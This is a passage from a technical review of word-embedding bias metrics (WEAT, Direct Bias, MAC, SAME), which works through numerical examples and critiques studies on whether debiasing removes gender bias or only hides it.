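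The two requirements are best understood as a minimum, because a metric can meet both and still be bad at ranking. For example, a metric that gives 0 for no bias and 1 for any bias, however slight, would meet both but give nearly every real embedding the same score of 1.

### What WEAT's effect size cancels out

WEAT's effect size is magnitude-comparable: it always lies between −2 and 2, so its size can be compared across sets of attribute words. But it is not unbiased-trustworthy, because a score of 0 does not guarantee that the embeddings are unbiased. Both properties result from how WEAT standardises the associations.

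Suppose a debiasing method changes every word's association from s to k × s + c, where k is a positive number and c is any constant. The mean association in each target group changes in the same way, so the difference between the groups becomes

(k × mean over X + c) − (k × mean over Y + c) = k × (mean over X − mean over Y)

Adding a constant to a list of numbers does not alter their spread, and multiplying them by k multiplies their standard deviation by k. The new effect size is therefore

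d = k × (mean over X − mean over Y) / (k × standard deviation) = the old effect size

The subtraction removes c, a constant lean that all the words share, and the division removes k, the overall size of the associations, so the effect size reflects neither. Schröder and colleagues use the same property to prove that the effect size always lies between −2 and 2.

In the four-occupation example, the associations are 0.20 for engineer, 0.16 for doctor, −0.20 for nurse and −0.16 for secretary, and the effect size is 1.99. Adding 0.30 to each gives 0.50, 0.46, 0.10 and 0.14. All four occupations now lean male, but the effect size is still 1.99.

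The p-value can also miss a skew or a small remaining bias. The permutation test compares sums over two groups of equal size, so a constant added to every association cancels out. Multiplying every association by a positive k multiplies the statistic for every split by k, so the order of the splits and the p-value stay the same.

*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) compares "dog" with "cat" in a real embedding, using "womanly" and "manly" as the attribute words. The difference in association was only 0.001, but the effect size was 2.0, the maximum. With only one word in each target group, the effect size shows the direction of a difference but not its magnitude.

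Researchers have nevertheless ranked debiasing methods by effect size. *Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) treats a higher effect size as a larger bias. It also warns that debiasing may amplify bias, because the test for mathematics and arts words was significant in GN-GloVe but not in ordinary GloVe. Amplification could explain this difference, but the associations could instead have shrunk while becoming more uniform within each group, which would also make the result more significant.

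### Two debiasing methods, two verdicts

Suppose that two debiasing methods, P and Q, each treat the embedding in the example. They leave these associations:

| Word | Before | After P | After Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.20 | 0.151 | 0.020 |
| doctor | 0.16 | 0.149 | 0.016 |
| nurse | −0.20 | 0.149 | −0.020 |
| secretary | −0.16 | 0.151 | −0.016 |

Method P has almost eliminated the stereotype but introduced a skew, so all four occupations now lean male by about 0.15. Gender-swapping similarly left BERT with little bias except skew. Method Q has kept the stereotyped pattern but shrunk it to a tenth of its former size, which is nearly the effect of removing nine-tenths of each word's projection on the gender direction. In this example, each word's cosines with "he" and "she" still average 0.30, as before.

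For P, the mean association is 0.150 in both groups:

d = (0.150 − 0.150) / 0.001 = 0

For Q, the means are 0.018 and −0.018, and the standard deviation is 0.0181:

d = (0.018 + 0.018) / 0.0181 = 1.99

Direct Bias, which averages the sizes of the leans, is 0.15 for P and 0.018 for Q.

| Metric | Before | After P | After Q | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT effect size | 1.99 | 0 | 1.99 | P |
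| WEAT difference, not standardised | 0.36 | 0 | 0.036 | P |
| Direct Bias | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.018 | Q |
| MAC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Tie |

WEAT gives P a perfect score and shows no improvement for Q, while Direct Bias shows a nine-tenths reduction in bias for Q and very little for P. Both embeddings are still biased under Schröder and colleagues' definition, but every word leans far less after Q, so Direct Bias seems to be the better measure of total bias.

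Which embedding is preferable depends on the use. Suppose a program takes an occupation and checks whether "he" or "she" is closer. After P, "engineer" has a cosine of about 0.376 with "he" and 0.225 with "she", and all four jobs are closer to "he" by a similar margin. After Q, the cosines for "engineer" are 0.310 and 0.290, which is much fairer. Now suppose the program starts from "she" and looks for the closest occupation. After P, the four jobs are practically level, at 0.2245 to 0.2255. After Q, "nurse" (0.310) is ahead of "engineer" (0.290). P is therefore the safer choice for this second program, and WEAT would have ranked it first. WEAT's zero correctly indicates no difference between the two groups of occupations, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the embedding is free of bias.

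Small changes can also move the effect size far from 0. If "doctor" and "secretary" exchange associations after P, engineer and doctor have 0.151 while nurse and secretary have 0.149. No association has changed by more than 0.002, but the difference between the group means is now 0.002 and the standard deviation is 0.001, so the effect size rises from 0 to 2. When debiasing has made the associations nearly equal, tiny irregularities determine the score. Schröder and colleagues' earlier paper contains a slightly flawed proof that WEAT misses skew. The proof assigns all the words the same association and an effect size of 0, but the effect size is then undefined. The small differences in P avoid this problem, and the conclusion holds.

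Leaving out the standard deviation lets the metric register the improvement after Q, as the plain difference between the group means falls from 0.36 to 0.036. P still scores zero, because the subtraction removes a shared lean regardless of later scaling. The fixed scale is also lost, since the maximum is now twice the distance between the average attribute vectors. The Embedding Coherence Test (ECT) can also miss a shared lean, because it compares the order of the target words' similarities to each group, and adding the same amount to every similarity with "he" does not change that order.

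Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, removed principal components one at a time from three static embeddings and calculated WEAT without dividing the difference by the standard deviation. Direct Bias fell almost to zero with the first component, while WEAT changed slowly and sometimes rose. Standardising cannot explain this result, because their version of WEAT responds to the size of the associations. The result suggests that some of the contrast between the target groups lies outside the main gender direction.

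### More bias, lower effect size

The effect size can also fall when bias grows. Suppose that "engineer" and "nurse" had associations of 0.60 and −0.60, and "doctor" and "secretary" 0.18 and −0.18. Every word then leans further than in the original example, and the gap between the two groups is wider. The difference between the group means rises from 0.36 to 0.78. But the words within each group now differ a good deal, which raises the standard deviation to 0.443, and

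d = 0.78 / 0.443 = 1.76

which is lower than the original 1.99. The effect size reaches 2 only if all the words within each group have the same association. It depends on how uniform the groups are as well as on how far apart they are.

Schröder and colleagues found a case like this in DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. They measured how strongly two selections of stereotypically male and female job titles were associated with 25 pairs of gender words. In the smaller selection, the male and female jobs formed clearly distinct groups. In the larger one, they overlapped slightly. Most people would say the smaller selection shows the more obvious bias, but it received the lower effect size.

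If both words in X have higher associations than both words in Y, the effect size cannot fall below 2/√3, or about 1.15. It comes closest to that minimum when one word is far from the other three. With m words in each group, the minimum is 2/√(2m − 1), which drops as the groups grow. Two perfectly separated groups of eight words could therefore score as little as 0.52, while groups that overlap may score 1.5.

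Schröder and colleagues still think that large differences in effect size are meaningful. In OpenAI's original GPT model, the male and female job titles had similar associations, and the effect size was low. In DistilBERT, the two groups overlapped little or not at all, and both effect sizes were high. Ranking embeddings by smaller differences is less reliable, but comparing several debiasing methods often requires it.

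WEAT can also miss a strong stereotype if the user divides the target words differently, because it tests only the stereotype that the user's grouping expresses. If X contains engineer and nurse, and Y contains doctor and secretary, the associations from the original example add up to zero within each group. The effect size is then 0, even though the vectors are unchanged.

### Why MAC ignores the direction of a lean

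MAC gives the same score to the embedding before debiasing, after P and after Q. The reason is simple. If m is the average of a word's cosines with "he" and "she", and s is the difference between them, the two cosines are m + s/2 and m − s/2. MAC averages the two cosine distances:

MAC = ((1 − m − s/2) + (1 − m + s/2)) / 2 = 1 − m

The association s cancels out, so MAC measures how close the target words are to the attribute words in general, not which group a word is closer to.

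Schröder and colleagues' earlier paper shows that this can both hide bias and make a neutral word look biased. If "he" and "she" pointed in exactly opposite directions, every word's two cosines would cancel, and MAC would be 1, its "no bias" value, even for a word identical to "she". If they are 60 degrees apart, a word exactly halfway between them is neutral, but it has a cosine of 0.866 with each. Its MAC is therefore 0.134, the lowest score possible with those two attribute words.

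The same paper classifies MAC as magnitude-comparable, which requires fixed highest and lowest scores, but the proof shows only that a score of 1 is usually reachable. The highest and lowest scores are 1 plus and 1 minus the length of the average attribute vector, so they change with the attributes. If the attributes are "he" and "she", scores can range from 0.134 to 1.866 when the two vectors are 60 degrees apart, but every score is 1 when they are opposite. MAC therefore fails both requirements, and Schröder and colleagues advise against using it.

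*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* makes a similar point using real data. To measure religious bias, Manzini and colleagues compared words for three religions with words taken from stereotypes about each. MAC gives every combination equal weight, so the distance from "quran" to a word from a stereotype about Jews counts as much as its distance to a word from a stereotype about Muslims. The score before debiasing was 0.859, which corresponds to an average cosine similarity of 0.141. When the Bayesian study added control words with no link to any of the stereotypes, a considerable share of them had similarities above that level. Manzini and colleagues had no such control group, so the rise to 0.934 after hard debiasing shows that the words moved apart on average, but not whether stereotyped pairs moved apart more than others.

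### How Direct Bias can follow the wrong direction

Direct Bias performed well on P and Q because the example has only one pair of attribute words, and that pair determines the gender direction. With several pairs, the usual procedure takes the first principal component as the gender direction. This component captures the greatest variation within the pairs, which may not be the variation that separates the groups.

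Schröder and colleagues prove this with a counterexample in two dimensions. With convenient numbers, the two pairs are

- male (−0.6, 0.8) and female (0.6, −0.8)
- male (−0.6, −0.8) and female (0.6, 0.8)

Both male words are on the left and both female words are on the right, so the horizontal direction separates the genders. But the words in each pair are farther apart vertically (1.6) than horizontally (1.2), so the first principal component is vertical, even though the male word is higher in one pair and lower in the other.

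| Target word | Association s | Direct Bias |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | −1.2 | 0 |

The word at (1, 0) leans female as strongly as any word could, yet its Direct Bias is zero. The word at (0, 1) has an association of zero but gets the maximum score. This second case is less convincing because the word is neutral only on average. The paper describes it as equally distant from both members of each pair, but its cosines are 0.8 and −0.8 with the first pair and −0.8 and 0.8 with the second. The word at (1, 0) is closer to the female word in both pairs, so that case alone shows that Direct Bias can miss a skew.

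Schröder and colleagues saw something similar with real vectors when they computed a direction from each of 25 gender pairs in BERT. The directions had little in common, and the first principal component mostly followed two pairs that differed greatly from the rest. Without those two, it represented the other 23 better. One or two unusual pairs can therefore change what Direct Bias measures. The researchers recommend checking how well the component matches the individual directions before relying on it. SAME, a metric from their earlier paper, averages the directions instead.

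That paper also gives some evidence that the choice matters. Schröder and colleagues trained many versions of BERT on sentences with known proportions of male and female pronouns for each occupation, then checked how well the metrics recovered those proportions. The principal component and the average direction were 10.9 degrees apart in versions where Direct Bias did about as well as a score based on the average direction, and 17.6 degrees apart in versions where it did much worse.

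The problem is probably milder in static embeddings, where the pairs tend to agree more. Bolukbasi and colleagues found one dominant component in word2vec. Kresin and colleagues report that the first component accounts for about 48% of the variation among gender pairs, and the first five for nearly 80%. One direction therefore dominates, but about half of the variation lies outside it.

Word frequency may distort the gender direction that debiasing methods remove. Wang and colleagues trained GloVe on a large body of text, then retrained it after duplicating sentences that contained "boy", which made the word more frequent without changing its meaning. The length of the difference vector between "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman". Its angles to the other gender difference vectors also changed more than the angles among those vectors did. Wang and colleagues'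 method, Double-Hard Debias, therefore removes a direction linked to frequency before computing the gender direction. On one type of WinoBias sentence, it reduced the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences to 7.7 points, compared with 19.7 for ordinary hard debiasing. This is consistent with frequency distorting the gender direction, but the researchers chose the direction to remove by testing which one improved debiasing most, so frequency may not be the whole explanation.

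### What WEAT can still confirm

Caliskan and colleagues built WEAT to confirm stereotypes stated in advance, and none of this shows that it fails at that task. Schröder and colleagues consider it useful for that purpose, but not for measuring how much bias there is. WEAT can still show, for example, that hard debiasing has left a career and family stereotype in place.

Some critics doubt even the positive results. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* argues that high scores arise too easily by chance, because WEAT averages the cosines for each word and then treats the averages as raw data. The study drew random cosines for 16 target words from a single distribution, so no bias could exist. One sample, chosen because it was unusual, had an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value. The study reports that about 38% of 10,000 random samples had an effect size at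 least as extreme. That figure is hard to reconcile with the set-up, because a standard t-test calculation gives less than a 1% chance of reaching 1.27 in either direction when 16 associations are independent and the groups do not differ. A low p-value should be about as rare, so the simulation does not discredit the test.

The effect size of 1.27 in the same sample sounds large, but the underlying difference could be close to zero. When the study compared individual cosine distances to one attribute set, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two target groups ran from 0.005 to 0.061.

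Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, WEAT can report an association even for an unbiased word, which they define as one with the same co-occurrence statistics for "man" and "woman". This happens when the attribute words differ in frequency, because frequent words tend to have longer vectors and cosine similarity divides by length. The effect is usually small for gender, since "man" and "woman" are about equally common, but it could matter for attribute sets such as pleasant and unpleasant words. In their earlier paper, Schröder and colleagues reply that many applications, such as grouping similar documents, use cosine similarity directly, so a difference in cosine affects their results whether or not it reflects a difference in the original text.

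## Does a metric designed to catch these biases rank embeddings better?

WEAT's effect size cancels out any bias that all the target words share, and Direct Bias can measure bias along a direction that does not separate the groups. Schröder and colleagues designed SAME (Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings) to avoid both problems. SAME is unbiased-trustworthy, meaning it reports "no bias" only when no target word is biased, and magnitude-comparable, meaning its highest and lowest possible scores are the same in every embedding. The evidence is mixed on whether it also ranks embeddings correctly.

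### From the word association to SAME

A word's association s(w, A, B) equals a cosine multiplied by ‖â − b̂‖, the distance between the average vectors of the two attribute sets. SAME divides by this distance, which differs between embeddings, and leaves only the cosine:

b(w, A, B) = s(w, A, B) / ‖â − b̂‖ = cos(w, â − b̂)

In the first example, dividing the association for "engineer" (0.336) by the distance (1.2) gives 0.28, the word's projection on the gender direction. Halving the distance would also halve the association, so the result would still be 0.28.

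The score for a set of target words W is the average size of these values, ignoring their signs:

SAME(W) = mean of |b(w, A, B)| over all w in W

SAME averages numbers that can't be negative, so its score is 0 only if b is 0 for every target word, which means that each word is equally similar, on average, to both groups. This makes the metric unbiased-trustworthy. It is also magnitude-comparable, because wherever the attribute words are, the score reaches 1 when every target word lies along â − b̂ and 0 when every one is at right angles to it. This holds provided that the averages â and b̂ differ, since otherwise there is no direction to measure along.

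SAME has the same form as Direct Bias with c = 1, but it finds the gender direction by averaging the attribute words, while Direct Bias usually takes the first principal component of several pairs. With a single pair, the two metrics are identical. In the two-dimensional counterexample to Direct Bias, the male words average (−0.6, 0) and the female words average (0.6, 0), so SAME measures bias along the horizontal axis. It scores the word at (1, 0) as 1 and the word at (0, 1) as 0, the reverse of Direct Bias.

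SAME also takes the target words as one list, so nobody has to decide which occupations belong in which group. To motivate this, Schröder and colleagues give an example from BERT, where they measured an effect size of 1.73 for "footballer" and "bishop" against "hairdresser" and "sociologist". They report that replacing "sociologist" with "nurse", which leans further towards the female words, lowered it to −0.09. That figure can't be right if the words lean as described, because two fully separated pairs always score at least 1.15. The argument for a single list doesn't depend on that figure, because regrouping the four occupations in the earlier example alone brought WEAT to zero.

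Dividing by the distance makes SAME insensitive to some changes that affect applications. Suppose a debiasing method moved "he" and "she" closer together along the gender direction and left every occupation where it was. The gap between an occupation's similarities to the two words would shrink, which would affect a program that compares them. SAME would not change, because it measures how far a word points along the gender direction rather than the size of that gap.

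### Separate scores for skew and stereotype

A single average cannot show whether the target words all lean the same way or in different directions. Schröder and colleagues therefore define two further scores from the same values of b:

skew = mean of b(w, A, B) over all w in W

stereotype = standard deviation of b(w, A, B) over all w in W

The skew score keeps its sign, so it also shows which group the words favour. Applied to the two invented debiasing methods, P and Q, the three scores give:

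| Score | Before | After P | After Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAME | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.018 |
| Skew | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Stereotype | 0.181 | 0.001 | 0.018 |

SAME ranks Q first, as Direct Bias did. The other two rows show that the bias remaining after P is almost all skew, which a single average would not reveal. This skew may not matter to a program that only compares occupations with each other.

Neither extra score is unbiased-trustworthy alone, because each misses the form of bias that the other measures. Using both solves this, because the mean and the standard deviation are both zero only if every b is zero. A summary table in a later version of the paper marks each score as trustworthy, which contradicts the paper's theorem.

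The printed formula for the stereotype score also differs from its description. It divides by the number of words outside the square root instead of inside, which gives the standard deviation divided by √|W|. For the four occupations, the printed formula gives 0.091 instead of 0.181. This doesn't change how embeddings rank on a fixed word list, but it produces smaller scores for longer lists.

### More than two groups

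For three or more groups, SAME takes one group as a reference and subtracts its average attribute vector from the average of each other group. Three groups give two directions, which normally span a plane. The metric scales the word's vector to length one and measures how much of that length lies in the plane. With perpendicular axes in the plane, this is

SAME(w) = √(cos(w, axis 1)² + cos(w, axis 2)²)

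The total does not depend on which group serves as the reference, but the separate cosines do, so they need careful reading.

The first version of the paper added the sizes of the components instead. If the two directions are perpendicular, a word halfway between them scores 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41, above the maximum of 1 that the paper claims to prove. The maximum also changes with the angle between the directions, so that version was not magnitude-comparable. The square root in the later version solves this, because √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1.

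*Whose Centre Holds?* (2026), a study of race in word embeddings, points out that measuring bias as a difference between two group averages assumes the two averages are symmetrical and equally informative. No formula for the difference removes this assumption. It may fail when text treats one group as the default and seldom names it, because the words that stand for that group then carry less information about it.

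### Planting a known bias in 330 models

Testing a bias metric is difficult because nobody knows how much bias an ordinary embedding contains. Schröder and colleagues therefore introduced the bias themselves. They chose 258 gender-neutral occupations and gave each a probability of appearing with a male pronoun. They then inserted the occupations into 30 sentence templates, such as "the [occupation] enjoyed [his/her] lunch", and picked pronouns according to those probabilities. Finally, they trained BERT further on these sentences with the pronouns hidden, so that it had to learn which pronoun went with which occupation.

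The researchers drew the probabilities from normal distributions with 11 different means, from 0.25 to 0.75, and 6 different standard deviations, from 0.10 to 0.35. Moving the mean away from 0.5 creates a skew, and increasing the standard deviation creates a stronger stereotype. They trained five models for each of the 66 combinations, 330 in total. To check that a model had learned the bias, they had it fill in pronouns in 20 new templates. They kept the model only if its answers matched the training proportions with an R² above 0.7. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line relationship with another.

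For individual words, the scores tracked the training proportions much less closely than the models' own pronoun choices did. The average R² was about 0.4 for SAME, 0.1 for Direct Bias and close to 0 for MAC. SAME and WEAT's word association s have the same R² because within one model they differ only by a constant factor, so this part of the experiment can't show any advantage of SAME over s.

The lead over Direct Bias is also less impressive than it looks, because Direct Bias drops the sign of each lean. The researchers therefore compared it with each occupation's distance from an even split, not with the probability of a male pronoun. Losing the sign lowers R² even when the direction is good. If the scores and the probabilities follow a bell curve centred on neutral, an R² of 0.4 falls to about 0.13 once both lose their signs, which is close to what Direct Bias achieved. The choice of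 direction probably matters too, since Direct Bias did worst in models where the principal component was furthest from the average direction, but the experiment does not separate the two effects.

The results varied widely between models. Schröder and colleagues suggest that some models may store the planted bias non-linearly, which affects their choice of pronouns but does not show up in cosines.

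### Whole sets of words

Comparing embeddings requires one score for the whole set of occupations. The researchers used the models' pronoun choices as the reference and summarised them by the mean probability of a male pronoun, the standard deviation of the probabilities, and their total distance from 0.5. SAME tracked the standard deviation and the total distance better than WEAT did, and the stereotype version tracked both much better still. This counts slightly against SAME, because total distance from 0.5 is the closest of the three to what SAME is supposed to measure.

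Only the skew version, which was built to detect a shared lean, had a significant relationship with the mean, and it accounted for about a fifth of the differences in average lean between models (R² = 0.21). This comparison was a poor test of the other metrics because the planted means ran equally far above and below 0.5. A score without a sign should be high at both ends, so it would have almost no straight-line relationship with the mean even if it measured the size of the skew perfectly.

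WEAT was also at a disadvantage. It requires two groups of occupations, which the researchers formed from human ratings of real stereotypes. But they had assigned the planted probabilities at random, so the groups did not necessarily match the biases the models learned. A model might have learned, for example, that nurses are mostly men and engineers mostly women. The test illustrates how much WEAT depends on the grouping, but it is weak evidence of how WEAT would perform if the grouping matched the bias. WEAT's score did vary with the spread of the probabilities, though R² does not indicate whether it rose or fell.

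### Stability across models and word lists

A useful metric should give similar scores to models with the same planted bias. Schröder and colleagues compared the spread of word scores within each set of five matching models. The average relative difference was 0.306 for Direct Bias, 0.150 for the word association s, 0.121 for SAME and 0.096 for the pronoun test. SAME divides by the distance between the attribute averages, which should reduce this variation, and it did so by about a fifth compared with s.

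They also checked how much each score depends on which occupations are on the list. For every model, they recalculated the score on 100 random halves of the list and recorded the average change as a fraction of the metric's full range.

| Metric | Average change |
|---|---|
| MAC | 0.0010 |
| SAME | 0.0016 |
| SAME, stereotype version | 0.0016 |
| Direct Bias | 0.0018 |
| SAME, skew version | 0.0022 |
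| WEAT effect size | 0.0397 |

WEAT changed 25 times as much as SAME. However, a stable metric isn't necessarily accurate. MAC is the most stable of all, yet it ignores which group a word leans towards. Dividing each change by the metric's full range also favours SAME, because cosines with a gender direction are usually small and SAME therefore uses only a narrow part of its scale from 0 to 1. WEAT's effect size regularly comes near its limits because WEAT divides by the spread of the associations.

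Even so, WEAT is unstable enough to affect rankings. A change of 0.0397 of the range is about 0.16 on a scale from −2 to 2, or 0.08 if the range is −1 to 1, as the paper states elsewhere. In Dev and Phillips's comparison of debiasing methods, hard debiasing and their own method were only 0.002 apart. They used a different embedding and different word lists, but a gap that small could easily reverse with another selection of words.

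Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2023) extended the planted-bias approach in *So Can We Use Intrinsic Bias Measures or Not?*, using a larger and more varied set of templates and several ethnic and religious groups. They again found that intrinsic metrics differed in stability and overall performance.

### From correlation to ranking

The planted-bias experiment measured how closely the scores follow the bias, not how often they put two models in the right order. A correlation allows a rough estimate of the second. If a score and the quantity it tracks follow a bell curve together, the share of pairs in the right order is

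1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation, the square root of R², and the angle is in radians. For the skew version, an R² of 0.21 means an r of about 0.46, which gives 65%. Guessing would give 50%. Ranking five models by how far they lean towards "he" involves ten pairs, so on average the skew version would get three or four of them wrong. The estimate is only rough, because the planted means were evenly spaced and did not follow a bell curve.

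Practitioners usually face a harder task, because the leading debiasing methods are likely to be much closer together than the planted means, which ran from 0.25 to 0.75. A score that makes this many mistakes across that range would probably make more when the differences are smaller.

If the attribute words are among the pairs that hard debiasing equalises, SAME is zero by construction. It then cannot help choose between two methods that both remove the gender direction.

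### What a low SAME score can hide

The guarantees apply only to the target and attribute words the user supplies, and they assume that bias is a difference in average cosine similarity. Within those limits, a score of exactly 0 rules out any lean, but real embeddings never score exactly 0, and small values are hard to interpret. If one occupation out of 258 has a lean of 0.5 and the rest have none, SAME is 0.0019. An embedding in which every occupation leans by 0.0019 gets the same score. The first embedding has a serious bias in one word, while the second is practically neutral, so users can miss bias confined to a few words unless they look at the individual values.

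The SAME score also depends on the number of dimensions. The cosine of two random vectors in n dimensions has an average absolute value of about √(2/(πn)), so an embedding of random numbers would score about 0.11 with 50 dimensions and 0.046 with 300, even though the scale runs from 0 to 1 in both cases, as magnitude-comparability requires. This difference affects comparisons between embeddings with different numbers of dimensions, but hardly affects comparisons between debiased versions of one embedding.

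SAME can also miss group information that doesn't lie along a straight line. In *Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs*, Kenneweg, Schröder and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks to predict from BERT's sentence vectors how stereotypically male or female an occupation is. A larger error means the vectors reveal less. They used a single-layer network, which can find only linear patterns, and a deeper one, which can also find nonlinear patterns. The debiasing methods they compared included Null-It-Out, which repeatedly removes the directions that a linear classifier uses to recognise gender.

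In models trained for a sentiment task, Null-It-Out raised the single-layer network's error from 0.0047 to 0.0154, not far from the 0.0197 from always guessing the average. But the deeper network's error fell from 0.0026 to 0.0011, so by that measure the stereotype had become easier to recover. On a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, Null-It-Out did better than the best version of Kenneweg and colleagues' own method on the linear test (0.0164 against 0.0110) but worse on the non-linear one (0.0059 against 0.0131). The errors varied considerably between runs, so this second reversal is less certain. The study did not include SAME, but SAME measures along a single direction, so it would be open to the same problem.

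How serious the problem is depends on how models store group information. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) compared linear and non-linear classifiers that identify which social group a text concerns, using vectors from a wide range of language models and eight datasets. The linear classifiers did very slightly better overall, but the non-linear ones had a clear advantage on Jigsaw, the largest dataset, and with some models. A linear measure is therefore a reasonable starting point. However, recognising a group in a text is a different task from measuring how far neutral words lean towards a group, and a trained classifier can find a better direction than the difference of averages that SAME uses.

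No independent test of SAME appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The evidence in its favour comes from its developers, and their planted-bias experiment used BERT instead of static embeddings. SAME's mathematical advantages over WEAT and Direct Bias hold for any set of vectors, including static embeddings, but its results in that experiment may not carry over to them.

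## Can a debiased embedding score well and still encode the bias?

A debiasing method can earn a perfect score because the metric measures exactly what the method removed. Hard debiasing subtracts each neutral word's projection on the gender direction g. Since g has length one, the new projection is

(w − (w · g) g) · g = w · g − (w · g)(g · g) = 0

Subtracting a vector w's projection onto a direction g leaves no component along g, even if g is random. Direct Bias computed with the same g is therefore zero in every hard-debiased embedding. SAME has the same weakness, because its score is zero after a method removes each vector's component along the difference between the two attribute averages. WEAT's word association is then also zero for every target word, which leaves its effect size undefined.

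A zero of this kind shows that the subtraction worked, but not whether the embedding has residual bias, the group information that someone can still recover by other means. For example, after Kresin and colleagues had brought Direct Bias almost to zero, WEAT still found associations.

The arithmetic of projection suggests where to look for the rest. Take two neutral words with vectors u and v of length one, and let a and b be their projections on g. After hard debiasing, their similarity is

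cos(u′, v′) = (u · v − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose two occupations have a similarity of 0.500 and each leans toward one gender by 0.08, the average in the Google News embedding. Debiasing lowers their similarity to 0.497 if they lean toward the same gender and raises it to 0.510 if they lean toward opposite genders. Pairs with little in common except gender change more, but most words keep their neighbours. For example, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

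### What Gonen and Goldberg recovered

Gonen and Goldberg built their 2019 experiments on this observation. They compared the hard-debiased Google News embedding and GN-GloVe, each with its untreated counterpart. They took the 50,000 most frequent entries in each embedding and dropped any that contained capitals, digits or punctuation, were longer than 20 characters, or were gendered by definition, such as "mother". They labeled each remaining word male or female by its projection on he − she in the untreated embedding, then tested whether they could still recover that label from the debiased vectors.

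The first experiment used the 500 words with the strongest male lean and the 500 with the strongest female lean. K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points without using labels, sorted them into two clusters. After hard debiasing, the clusters matched the original male and female labels for 92.5% of the words, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

The second experiment measured a word's bias as the share of its nearest neighbours that originally leaned male. A debiased "nurse" may have no lean of its own and still have mostly neighbours that originally leaned female. Gonen and Goldberg correlated this share with each word's original lean, first for the whole vocabulary and then for a list of professions.

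They also repeated three of WEAT's gender tests: career against family, mathematics against arts, and science against arts. They used first names to represent the two genders, because both debiasing methods already handle explicit words such as "girl" and "brother" well. All six results were significant, with p-values of 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467 after hard debiasing and 0.000077, 0.00031 and 0.0064 for GN-GloVe. WEAT ignores the overall size of the associations, so these results confirm that the stereotypes survived but don't show how much they weakened.

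The last experiment trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on 1,000 of the 5,000 most strongly biased words, then used it to predict the labels of the other 4,000. The version used can draw curved boundaries between groups.

| Test | Google News, untreated | After hard debiasing | GloVe, untreated | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
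| Correlation with neighbours, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the two methods mostly hide gender bias instead of removing it. They consider the link between "nurse" and "she" a minor concern. In their view, discrimination is more likely when a program associates one implicitly gendered word with another. For example, a CV-screening program trained on past decisions could learn to favor words typical of men's CVs, even if its training data contained no pronouns.

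The table is less useful for deciding which method is better. GN-GloVe leaves less gender information when measured by clustering, as k-means misplaced 144 of its 1,000 words and only 75 of the hard-debiased ones. Hard debiasing leaves less when measured by the classifier or either correlation. K-means follows the largest division in the data, while a classifier that learns from labels can use small differences. A method that made gender a less prominent division without erasing it would therefore do well on clustering and badly on classification. This may have happened with GN-GloVe, but the experiments cannot confirm it because they did not compare the methods under equal conditions. The base embeddings came from different training programs and text. The vocabularies also differed, with 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe, so the 5,000 "most biased" words made up 19%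 of the first and 10% of the second.

### The same tests under better control

In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) compared debiasing methods on equal terms by training word2vec on a newswire collection and on Wikipedia, then applying every method to both. They chose the most biased words using a separate gender direction, computed from 23 word pairs in a standard analogy test, so the labels did not come from the direction that debiasing had removed.

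Their own contribution, the names intervention, also swaps first names, because these still carry gender from one sentence to the next after counterfactual data augmentation has swapped the pronouns. It pairs 2,500 male names with 2,500 female names that are similar in frequency and in how strongly they indicate gender.

On Wikipedia, the embedding with the best WEAT scores still grouped its words by gender. It was produced by a version of hard debiasing that also equalised the paired names, and this changed the effect sizes of the three gender tests from 1.64, 1.51 and 1.88 to −0.46, −0.42 and 0.85. Only the methods that swapped names in the text substantially broke up the clusters, reducing their match with gender by 49% on average across the two collections.

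Kenna (2021), in *Using Adversarial Debiasing to Remove Bias from Word Embeddings*, tested a method that Gonen and Goldberg had expected to fail in the same way. Adversarial debiasing trains the embedding alongside a second model that predicts each word's gender projection, and penalises the embedding when the prediction succeeds. Clustering accuracy was 99.4% before debiasing, 88.9% after projection and 66% after adversarial debiasing. The correlation with neighbours fell from 0.884 to 0.693 after projection and to 0.431 after adversarial debiasing.

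The improvement is large, but the training text was a single book, Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, which yielded only 1,312 distinct words. The 200 most biased words in each direction made up almost a third of that vocabulary. Kenna also did not measure whether the vectors were still useful, and an embedding that had lost most of its structure would do well on both tests.

### Is the recovered information about gender?

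Ethayarajh and colleagues defend projection with a theorem. A word w counts as unbiased with respect to a pair such as man–woman if it has the same co-occurrence statistic with both. The statistic for "man" is the dot product of w with the vector that "man" has as a neighbour, so the two are equal when

w · (man as neighbour − woman as neighbour) = 0

Under idealised conditions, neighbour vectors are rescaled word vectors, and the requirement becomes w · (man − woman) = 0. Subtracting w's projection onto man − woman meets this requirement. The result is equivalent to training on text in which w has the same statistics for "man" and "woman".

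The theorem assumes that the embedding reproduces the co-occurrence statistics exactly, and that debiasing removes the whole space spanned by the pairs' difference vectors without first rescaling the word vectors. Standard hard debiasing instead scales every vector to length one and removes only one principal component.

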